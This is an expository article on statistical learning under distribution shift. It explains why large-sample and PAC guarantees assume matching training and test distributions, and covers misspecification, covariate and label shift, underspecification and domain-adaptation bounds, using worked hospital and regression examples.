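# Why large-sample theory fails under distribution shift, and what has been proposed for out-of-distribution generalisation

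## What large-sample guarantees promise, and what a shift changes

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a predictive model's ability to work on data from a different distribution than its training data. Hospitals and banks fit models to past records and then use them on new people, who seldom come from exactly the same population. Any such difference between training and deployment data is a distribution shift.

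Large-sample theory, or asymptotic theory, describes how statistical estimates behave as the number of observations grows without limit. Computational learning theory, which dates from the 1970s and 1980s, gives similar guarantees for finite samples. Both show that, with enough examples, a fitted model will do nearly as well as the best model of its kind. But both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this the fundamental assumption of classic supervised learning. They cite studies in which models with low average training error often did worse than random guessing under severe shift.

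### Loss, risk and empirical risk minimisation

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease from medical records. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) uses records with two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has the disease. Suppose also that the markers are blood oxygen and a protein that rises with inflammation, the disease is pneumonia, and every training record comes from one hospital at sea level. The input x is the pair of readings, the label y is sick or well, and a predictor f is any rule that turns readings into a diagnosis.

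A loss is a number that scores a single prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f is its expected loss under a distribution. R_P(f) is the risk under the training distribution P, and R_Q(f) is the risk under the test distribution Q, which describes the patients on whom the hospital will use f. With the 0–1 loss, risk is an error rate, so R_P(f) = 0.05 means f misdiagnoses one patient in twenty from P.

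We cannot compute R_P(f) because we do not know P, but we can compute the average loss over the n training records, called the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from some class of predictors. Least squares is ERM with a squared loss, and maximum likelihood estimation is generally another instance of ERM.

ERM relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws settles at the expected value. If the records are independent draws from P, the average loss of any fixed f settles at R_P(f). This is the most basic use of the same-distribution assumption, because the average settles at the risk under whichever distribution supplied the records. However many records the sea-level hospital supplies, their average loss estimates R_P(f). A validation set that the hospital holds back from its own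 records also estimates R_P(f), however carefully the hospital keeps it apart from training.

### Consistency and asymptotic normality

Let θ be the vector of the predictor's parameters, such as the weights on the two markers. Let θ_P be the parameters with the lowest risk under P, and θ_n the ones that ERM picks from n records. ERM is consistent if θ_n gets arbitrarily close to θ_P as n grows. When the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of θ, consistency requires little else. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (Brunel, 2025) shows that θ_n then approaches the set of risk minimisers with probability one, as long as that set is closed and bounded. If several parameter vectors tie for the lowest risk, the theorem does not determine which of them θ_n ends up near.

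Asymptotic normality adds a rate of convergence and the shape of the error distribution. The usual conditions are that the risk has a single minimiser, away from the edge of the allowed parameters, and curves upward in every direction around it. Then √n(θ_n − θ_P) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance S⁻¹BS⁻¹, where S is the curvature of R_P at θ_P and B is the variance, from one record to the next, of the slope of the loss there. The estimate varies less when the curvature is stronger and the slopes are less noisy. The factor √n means that four times the data halves the typical error, and the covariance is used to compute standard errors and confidence intervals. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simpler form of the same result, again for independent draws from one distribution.

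θ_P, S and B are all properties of P, and Q appears nowhere in the formula. A confidence interval from a larger sample is therefore a narrower interval around θ_P. If some other vector θ_Q has the lowest risk under Q, the interval does not drift towards it. Whether θ_P and θ_Q differ depends on the kind of shift and on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that its class lacks the true relation between input and label.

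### A PAC bound

Large-sample results describe a limit, while a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound gives a number of examples, which depends on how rich the class of predictors is. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With two markers, each patient is a point in the plane. Rules that classify patients as sick if they fall on one side of a straight line can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed patients, but never all sixteen labellings of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

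Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the classic bound, which Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Let H be the class of rules, and suppose that some rule in H gives every patient the right diagnosis. If the number of training examples m is at least

C × (VCdim(H) / ε) × log(1 / (δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m examples has error at most ε on new draws from the same distribution. So m is of order VCdim/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The "approximately" in the name is ε, the error rate that the user will accept. The "probably" is δ, the chance of an unlucky training sample. C is a fixed constant.

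*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) removed the logarithmic factor for a suitably designed learner. If no rule in H is perfect, ERM needs on the order of VCdim/ε² examples to come within ε of the best rule in H, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. Halving ε then takes four times the data instead of twice. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no bound, and one can construct a distribution for which no finite sample is enough, according to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

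For large neural networks, bounds of this type are usually too loose to be useful, even when P and Q are identical. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that they become informative only once there are about as many examples as network parameters. The proof is still the clearest way to see which step requires P and Q to match.

The argument is short when H is a finite list of rules. A bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than a fraction ε of patients, has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of making no mistakes on m independent patients. This bound shrinks exponentially in m. The chance that at least one bad rule makes no mistakes is at most the sum of these chances over all the bad rules, so it is also small when m is large enough. For a list of a million rules, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 370 patients are enough.

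When the new patients come from Q, a rule is bad if it errs on more than 5% of them, but the training sample can reveal only errors on patients from P. If all the rule's errors are on readings that never occur in P, the probability that it makes no errors on the training sample is 1, whatever m is.

Aaronson and colleagues measure the overlap between P and Q with a number ρ. It is the lowest ratio of a set's probability under P to its probability under Q, taken over all sets of inputs that have probability at least ε under Q. If the correct diagnosis for given readings is the same under P and Q, the earlier bound also holds for Q, with ερ in place of ε. With ρ = 0.1, the hospital needs about 3,700 patients instead of 370. With ρ = 0 there is no bound, and they think this is true of most cases people care about in practice.

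### The part of the error that more data does not remove

Write f_n for the predictor that ERM picks from n records, and f_P for the best predictor in the class under P. Then

R_Q(f_n) = R_P(f_P) + [R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_P)] + [R_Q(f_n) − R_P(f_n)].

R_P(f_P) is the lowest risk under P that the chosen class allows. The difference R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_P) is the estimation error under P, which arises because the sample is finite. The classical theorems control this error, and it goes to zero as n grows. The remaining term is the gap between the same predictor's risks under Q and P. For any fixed f, this gap is R_Q(f) − R_P(f), which does not depend on n.

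The gap can change as n grows, because the fitted predictor changes. If f_n converges to f_P, the gap converges to R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P), which the theory doesn't require to be zero. It can even be negative if the new patients are easier cases. Suppose the floor is 4%, the estimation error with 1,000 records is 2 percentage points, and the gap is 10 points. The error on Q is then 16%. With 100,000 records, the estimation error might fall to 0.2 points, but if the gap stays at 10 points, the error on Q is still 14.2%.

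Zhao lists three ways for a predictor with tiny risk under P to fail under Q: the new inputs fall where there was no training data, the labels follow a different rule, or the predictor relies on a shortcut that worked only under P.

The gap is easy to measure with labels from Q, but those labels are usually unavailable. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that 738 labelled patients from Q are enough to estimate R_Q(f) to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, provided the hospital did not use them to choose f.

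### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Suppose the sea-level hospital starts taking transfers from smaller clinics, which choose whom to send using only the two readings. The hospital now sees far more patients with low oxygen and high inflammation. A patient with given readings is as likely to have pneumonia as before, because the clinics considered nothing else.

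Under label shift, the share of each label changes while the inputs that go with each label keep their distribution. In a bad winter, pneumonia goes from 10% of the hospital's patients to 30%, but readings are distributed as before among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. The probability of pneumonia given the readings does change, which distinguishes label shift from covariate shift, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, if certain readings are three times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it, a patient with those readings had a 25% chance of pneumonia before the winter and has a 56% chance during it.

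Concept shift is a change in the distribution of the label given the input; some papers call it posterior drift. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level. Move the model to such a city, and an oxygen reading that meant trouble at the coast may belong to a healthy resident. The spread of readings changes as well, so this one move alters both the inputs and what they mean. (By this definition label shift is usually a concept shift too, though a tame one, since the new base rate accounts for the whole change.)

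Under subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and test in different proportions. Suppose the model misdiagnoses 20% of patients with chronic lung disease and 4% of everyone else. If 5% of patients have chronic lung disease, the overall error is 4.8%. If 40% do, it is 10.4%, although the error rate within each group is unchanged.

A new domain is a source that supplied no training data, such as a second hospital with its own oximeters, laboratory, admission rules and patients. Any or all of the changes above may occur there together, and nothing guarantees that any part of the distribution stays the same.

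Each of these names assumes that part of the distribution stays the same, and is useful only if it does. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether that assumption is believable. For example, if a doctor at the transfer clinics also sends on patients because they look ill, the readings no longer account for the whole selection, and the distribution of the label given the input may change after all.

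### Domain adaptation and domain generalisation

A modeller's options for handling a shift also depend on what data from Q are available. In domain adaptation the modeller has some, usually unlabelled inputs and sometimes a few labels as well. The second hospital might send 5,000 pairs of readings without the diagnoses. In domain generalisation the test domain is unseen. The modeller has labelled records from several hospitals and must build a model for one that nobody has picked yet. Liu and colleagues treat adaptation as the special case of out-of-distribution generalisation in which the modeller has some prior knowledge of the test distribution.

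Unlabelled inputs reveal how the readings differ between the two hospitals. Under label shift, they can also reveal the new share of pneumonia, as long as the readings of the sick and the well differ. They do not generally reveal concept shift, because two hospitals could send identical sets of readings while their patients had pneumonia at quite different rates. No method could tell those hospitals apart without diagnoses, though a few labelled records might be enough. In domain generalisation, even the readings from the next hospital are missing, so methods have to use the differences among the training hospitals as a substitute for the difference between them and the next one.

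Each of the main remedies for distribution shift therefore needs either some data from Q or some assumption about it.

| Remedy | What it needs to know or assume about Q |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), that is, how much more likely each input is in test than in training; the same distribution of the label given the input as in P; no inputs that P never produces |
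| Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) | A set of candidate distributions that includes Q; in the version based on groups, group labels in training and a Q that resembles some mixture of those groups |
| Causal and invariant prediction | Some features whose relation to the label is the same in Q as in every training domain, and training domains that differ enough to expose the features without that property |
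| Sampling many domains | That the test domain comes from the same population of domains as the training domains |
| Broad pretraining | That the pretraining data cover something close to Q, which is hard to check when nobody outside the developer knows what the data contain |

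## When more data leads to the wrong answer, and when it does not

Covariate shift leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. A well-specified model can therefore learn that relation from a large enough training sample, after which a change in the inputs does no harm. If the model is misspecified, its parameters converge to values that depend on which inputs were common in training, and more data only brings them closer to those values.

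### What a misspecified model converges to

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied what happens when no parameter values give the true distribution. The estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may not be the quantity the statistician wanted.

As the sample grows, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the member of the model class closest to the true distribution P in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much log-probability a model loses, on average, compared with P. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument for this. For a given θ, the average log-likelihood converges to its expected value under P. This value is a constant minus the KL divergence between P and the model,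 so the θ that maximises the expected log-likelihood also minimises the divergence.

When the model predicts a label from an input, maximum likelihood therefore converges to the θ that minimises

E over x from P of D(x, θ),

where D(x, θ) is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the label at x and the model's. Covariate shift leaves D alone and changes only the distribution over which we average it. If no θ makes D zero everywhere, the best θ is a compromise between errors at different inputs, and P sets the weight of each input in that compromise. Under Q the weights differ, and so, usually, does the best θ.

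Least squares is the special case with normally distributed noise of constant variance. Suppose the truth is y = x², with no noise, and we fit a straight line. If the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the slope converges to Cov(x, x²)/Var(x) = (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, and the intercept to 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The limit is y = x − 1/6, with a risk of 1/180. Its typical error is about 0.07, which many people would accept given that y ranges from 0 to 1.

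On inputs uniform on [1, 2], the same line has a risk of 241/180, or about 1.34. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83 when the answer is 4. The best line on [1, 2] is y = 3x − 13/6, and its risk is again 1/180. The two risks differ by exactly 4/3, and no number of examples from [0, 1] will close that gap. With ten examples the fitted line varies around y = x − 1/6, and with ten million it matches that line to about three decimal places.

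The trouble isn't confined to extrapolation. In the middle row of this table, every test input lies inside the training range.

| Test inputs, uniform on | Best line there | Risk of the best line | Risk of y = x − 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | y = x − 1/6 | 1/180 | 1/180 |
| [1/2, 1] | y = 3x/2 − 13/24 | 1/2880 | 1/180 |
| [1, 2] | y = 3x − 13/6 | 1/180 | 241/180 |

On [1/2, 1] the fitted line has exactly the same risk as in training, so monitoring its error would not reveal that this risk is 16 times that of the best line there. Importance weighting can correct the fit on [1/2, 1], because half the training inputs fall there, but not on [1, 2], where there are none.

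In *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), Buja, Berk and colleagues describe this dependence for linear regression in general. When the true relationship is nonlinear, the slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a regression as well-specified if its parameters are the same under every acceptable input distribution. It adds that real data only ever show degrees of misspecification.

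The covariance S⁻¹BS⁻¹ from the theory of asymptotic normality, called the sandwich formula, remains valid when the true relationship is curved. Comparing its standard errors with the textbook ones can expose misspecification without any data from Q. Buja and colleagues did this for a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The sandwich standard error for the share of industrial property was 84% larger than the textbook one, which cut its t-value from 2.82 to 1.53. A gap like that means the linear model is wrong or the noise is uneven. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since some misspecifications leave the textbook standard errors correct.

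### Why a well-specified model escapes

Now suppose that some θ* gives the true distribution of the label at every input. Then D(x, θ*) is zero at every x. Since D is never negative, θ* minimises the average of D over any distribution of inputs, including P and Q. Feng and Tian (2024) give this proof in their lecture slides, *Covariate Shift*, and trace the analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, compared ordinary maximum likelihood with versions that weight the training examples. Ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically best when the model is well specified. Under misspecification, weighting by the density ratio is asymptotically best, but at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between the density ratio and equal weights.

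In the example, adding an x² term to the line is enough to correct the error. Fitted to inputs from [0, 1], the quadratic converges to y = x², which is also right on [1, 2], even though P and Q do not overlap. The PAC bound of Aaronson and colleagues gives no guarantee without overlap, because it allows for rules that are perfect on P and arbitrary elsewhere. A quadratic's values on [0, 1] determine its values everywhere, so assuming that the relation is quadratic removes the need for overlap.

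Feng and Tian also require the risk under P to curve upward around θ*. If the risk is nearly flat in some direction, it is hard to distinguish between parameters along that direction using the training data.

### How much data the exception costs

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how large the test error is at a given sample size. Their answer depends on two Fisher information matrices. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from θ*. Write I_P for the matrix when the inputs come from P, and I_Q for the matrix when they come from Q. (Ge and colleagues write I_S and I_T, for source and target.)

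I_P determines how accurately the training data locate θ*. In a well-specified model, S and B in the sandwich formula both equal I_P, so the covariance of the estimate is about I_P⁻¹/n. I_Q determines what an error in the parameters costs in test. An estimate that misses θ* by a small vector Δ has excess risk of about ½ΔᵀI_QΔ under Q, where excess risk means risk above that of the best predictor in the class. Averaging this cost over the estimation error gives

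expected excess risk under Q ≈ Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / 2n,

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If P and Q are the same, the trace is just the number of parameters d.

Ge and colleagues prove a finite-sample version of this. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) log(d/δ)/n. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For any estimator, even one that uses full knowledge of both input distributions, some true parameter in the region they consider gives an expected excess risk of at least Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/(50n). So in a well-specified model, unlabelled records from the test hospital can improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by at most a constant factor and a logarithmic factor.

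The upper bound requires the slope and curvature of the training loss to concentrate around their expected values at the usual rate. The loss must have a bounded third derivative on inputs from both P and Q, and the training loss must have a single minimum. The lower bound also requires invertible information matrices that change smoothly with the parameters, and a convex excess risk. The sample size n must exceed a threshold that grows polynomially with the number of parameters. For linear regression with a large shift in the mean of the inputs, the threshold is of order d³, where d is the number of features, so 20 features would require roughly 8,000 examples before the bound applies.

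There is no condition on the density ratio, which may be unbounded. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, make the same point about well-specified linear regression, where error on Q depends on how the second moments of the inputs compare under P and Q. This is a much milder measure than the density ratio.

Suppose a hospital on a plateau fits a linear regression that predicts length of stay from several features, including the altitude of the patient's home. Among its patients, altitude has a standard deviation of 0.1 km, so its variance is 0.01 km². The test hospital serves valleys and mountain villages with the same average altitude but a standard deviation of 1 km, so the variance is 1 km². If altitude is uncorrelated with the other features, it contributes 1/0.01 = 100 to the trace, compared with 1 if there were no shift.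 The plateau hospital therefore needs 100 times as many records to keep the error due to altitude as low as it would be without the shift.

With a standard deviation of 10 metres, the factor would be 10,000. As the training variance goes to zero, the factor grows without limit. At zero, I_P has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds, because the records contain no information about the effect of altitude.

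Extrapolation is expensive for the same reason. In the next table the training inputs are again uniform on [0, 1] and the test inputs uniform on [1, 2], but the truth is now x² plus noise with variance 1. (For the straight line, the trace of 14 gives the cost of estimation alone.)

| Model | Trace with no shift | Trace for test inputs on [1, 2] | Excess risk on [1, 2] with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
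| Straight line | 2 | 14 | 4/3 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 255 | 0 |
| Cubic | 4 | 5,884 | 0 |

Under squared loss with this noise, the excess risk due to estimation is about the trace divided by n. The quadratic starts to predict better than the straight line at roughly 200 examples. The cubic can also represent the true function, but it needs roughly 4,400 examples to beat the line, because the effect of a small error in its extra coefficient grows quickly outside the training range.

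In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) defended importance weighting against critics who argued that it is unnecessary because a complex enough model will contain the truth. They replied that overly complex models have huge variance, so the modeller has to choose a level of complexity. Cross-validation on held-out training data, the usual way to choose it, is heavily biased under covariate shift.

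### Are large networks approximately well-specified?

Ge and colleagues think the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because large models are so expressive that almost any true relation lies close to some member of the model class. They call such settings "approximately" well-specified.

The theorem of Ge and colleagues probably does not cover large neural networks. It applies only when the sample size n exceeds a polynomial in the number of parameters, and large networks often have more parameters than training examples. A bigger network makes good specification more plausible, but it also raises the sample size the theorem requires. Networks also generally have many minima, though this may matter less, because Ge and colleagues obtain the same rate for phase retrieval, where θ and −θ always fit equally well.

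A bigger problem arises when the model class is only approximately well specified. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the class contains a predictor within ε of the truth at every input, under P or Q. This is about as strong a form of approximate specification as one could ask for. They show that even with unlimited data, ERM can have a squared error on Q of almost Cε², where C is the largest value of the density ratio, while the good predictor's squared error is at most ε².

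Suppose a model predicts a severity score, 1% of the training patients are over 90, and the test site is a nursing home where everyone is over 90. The density ratio for patients over 90 is then 100. One predictor is off by 0.05 for every patient. Another is exactly right for patients under 90 and off by 0.5 for the rest. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 in training, but if the second has even a slightly lower error, ERM will select it given enough data. Its mean squared error in the nursing home is 0.25, which is 100 times that of the first.

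This example shows that closeness to the truth is not enough for Shimodaira's result to carry over. It is a worst case with only two predictors to choose from, so we can't conclude from it that trained networks behave this way.

Amortila and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids the problem without any information about Q. It compares two predictors only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least 3ε. In the nursing-home example, the two predictors differ by 0.05 on patients under 90 and by at least 0.45 on patients aged 90 or over. With a threshold of 0.15, the algorithm compares them only on the older group and chooses the better predictor. The error of the chosen predictor is then of order ε² in the limit, whatever the density ratio.

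### More parameters than examples

Classical theory assumes many more examples than parameters. Analyses of the opposite case mostly study linear regression or random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Such a model can interpolate, meaning it fits every training example exactly, including the noise, and still predict well on P. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. It happens when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. The model fits the signal in the strong directions and the noise in the weak ones, where the noise has little effect on predictions because new inputs from P vary little in those directions.

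Inputs from Q may extend in that direction, which is the altitude problem with thousands of features instead of one. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, in a well-specified linear model. The excess risk falls at the same rate as without a shift if Q's overall variance in the weak directions is similar to or smaller than P's, and the shift in the strong directions is bounded.

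If Q has a lot of variance in the weak directions, the rate can get much worse. In one construction, a penalty that makes the excess risk on P fall like 1/n leaves a constant excess risk on Q, and no other penalty makes the risk on Q fall faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which discards the weak directions before fitting, achieves the 1/n rate on Q in the same construction if the signal lies in the strong directions.

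Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, come closer to testing the claim about large networks. Their random-feature model is nearly well-specified: its best version approximates the true function at every input with an error that goes to zero. As the sample grows, the excess risk on P goes to zero, but the excess risk on Q stays above a constant proportional to the noise in the training labels and the size of the shift. Part of this constant shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider, and averaging several independently trained models has a similar effect. Simulations with 40 training examples in 40 dimensions showed the same pattern.

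*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) also shows that width helps. It derives the exact test error in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion. Once the model has more features than examples, adding features never raises the error on Q. But in this limit a model can learn only linear functions of the inputs, and the labels in this setup come from a linear function. The result therefore concerns error from noise and limited data, and provides little evidence about a network that has learned a function of the wrong shape.

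Simchowitz and colleagues analyse models that add a function of simple features to a function of complex ones. They show that ERM learns the simple part faster, so a large shift in the simple features does less damage than the density ratio suggests. In their experiments on synthetic data, image benchmarks and imitation learning, deep networks were consistently more robust to shifts in simple features than to shifts in complex ones. This is some evidence that a trained network can be accurate in how it uses some features while still being inaccurate in how it uses others.

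### Models without a fixed form

A nonparametric model assumes only that the relation is smooth in some sense, and it estimates the relation near each input mostly from nearby examples. Even when the model class contains the true relation, examples from one region therefore help little in estimating the relation in another. In the setting of Amortila and colleagues, which assumes no particular structure, a density ratio of up to C can cut the effective sample size by a factor of C. For the nursing home, 10,000 training records would then have an effective sample size of about 100.

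Unweighted fitting can fall short even without misspecification. As Ge and colleagues recount, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) studied reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, a rich class of smooth functions. Plain ERM over such a class is provably suboptimal under covariate shift. If the density ratio is bounded, kernel ridge regression, which penalises rough functions, attains the best possible rate without weights, given the right penalty. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, a version that weights the examples by a truncated density ratio attains that rate.

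The right penalty depends on the size of the shift, which the modeller may not know. Wang (2023) avoids this problem by using pseudo-labels, which are one model's predictions for unlabelled inputs from Q. The modeller uses them in place of the missing labels to choose among candidate fits. When density ratios are bounded, the method is optimal even if the modeller does not know the size of the shift in advance.

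## Predictors that agree in training and disagree in test

A well-specified model extrapolates correctly only if the training data determine its parameters. The plateau hospital could not learn the effect of altitude if all its patients lived at the same altitude, and the same problem can arise with any kind of predictor. Suppose two predictors agree on every input that P can produce but differ elsewhere. They then have the same empirical risk at every sample size and the same score on any validation set from P. Even unlimited data from P cannot show which of them is right, a problem statisticians call non-identification.

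The number of such predictors can be enormous. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count them for functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. If the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, about 288 quintillion functions fit them, divided equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). One is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. Another returns the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, which gives f(0) = 9. If P produces only the inputs 4, 8 and 11, a million more examples will repeat the same three facts and rule out none of these functions.

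### The red pixel and the grue emerald

Aaronson and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits the training data looks only at the animal. Another is "cat XOR pixel colour", which gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

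| Image | Answer of the animal-only rule | Answer of the XOR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | Dog | Cat |

The training set contains only the kinds of image in the top two rows, which both rules classify correctly. If every test image has a yellow pixel, the animal-only rule has 0% error and the XOR rule has 100% error. The model class is well specified, since it contains the right rule, and the two rules are nearly equally easy for a neural network to represent.

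Aaronson and colleagues point out that nobody seriously expects a real network to fail in this way. But classical learning theory cannot explain why it doesn't, because a PAC bound applies equally to every rule that fits the data. The explanation has to involve the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

They present the example as a modern version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far has been green, which is also what we would see if emeralds were grue. The same evidence therefore supports equally well the predictions that emeralds will be green in 2031 and that they will be blue.

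Goodman argued that "grue" seems needlessly complicated only because in our language we need a date to define it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green as "grue until January 1, 2030 and bleen thereafter", and they would think green was the contrived concept.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem also arises in practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from P.

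D'Amour and colleagues start with a simulated epidemic, in which the model is exactly right. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine little besides that difference. For example, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 0.4% in the first case and 30% in the second. When they fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D where the fitting started. Epidemiologists get around this by using other data, such as how long patients stay infectious.

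In their best-known experiment, they trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out images, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict which models would do better on the corrupted ones, as the confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero.

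Thirty versions of a larger model, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, did far better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5% accuracy. Their accuracy still varied much more on some kinds of corrupted images than on ordinary ones. For example, the standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast and 0.1 on ordinary images.

In another case, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. They trained the scores to predict pressure inside the eye, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The scores differed only in which variant they kept from each cluster. They performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance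 varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British group and no better on the non-British group.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best predictor under P relies on a pattern that will not hold under Q. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Structural failure should produce the same defect in every training run, while underspecification makes behaviour vary between runs.

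By this test, underspecification explains only a small part of the ImageNet result. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, and changing the seed shifted that accuracy by two or three points. The rest of the drop may still not be structural, because changing the seed reaches only a few of the predictors that fit the data, and much more robust ones may exist that this pipeline never finds.

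Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for alternative predictors by training several copies of a model together, with a penalty that pushed the copies to respond to different features of the input. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, three copies gave identical answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, validation accuracy on P is not a reliable way to choose a model for Q.

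### A bound based on the distance between P and Q

Several theorems do carry a guarantee from P to Q, and each needs an assumption that the training data cannot supply. The most influential comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every rule h in a class H,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The first term is the rule's ordinary risk under P. The second measures how much P and Q differ on the sets of inputs where two rules in H disagree. Each such set has a probability under P and a probability under Q, and half the HΔH-divergence is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of R_P and R_Q that any single rule in H can achieve.

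The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q.
2. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on P plus half the divergence.
3. On P, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

The bound is the sum of these terms. If a rule has 4% error on P, half the divergence is 10 percentage points and λ is 5%, its error on Q is at most 19%.

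The modeller can estimate the divergence without labels from Q by training a classifier to tell whether an input came from P or Q. The classifier is chosen from those defined by the disagreement sets, and the better the best one does, the larger the divergence. Finding the best one is usually computationally infeasible, so in practice people use an approximation.

But λ depends on labels from Q, so without them the modeller must assume it is small. If it is large, no rule in H works well on both distributions, and making the distributions look more alike may not help, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. This matters for methods that learn features whose distribution is the same under P and Q. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which such features allow a small error on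 P but do not guarantee a small error on Q. To see how this can happen, suppose half the patients in each of two hospitals are sick, and a network learns a feature that equals 1 only for the sick patients of the first hospital and the healthy patients of the second. The feature has the same distribution in both hospitals, but a rule that predicts "sick" exactly when the feature equals 1 is always right in the first hospital and always wrong in the second.

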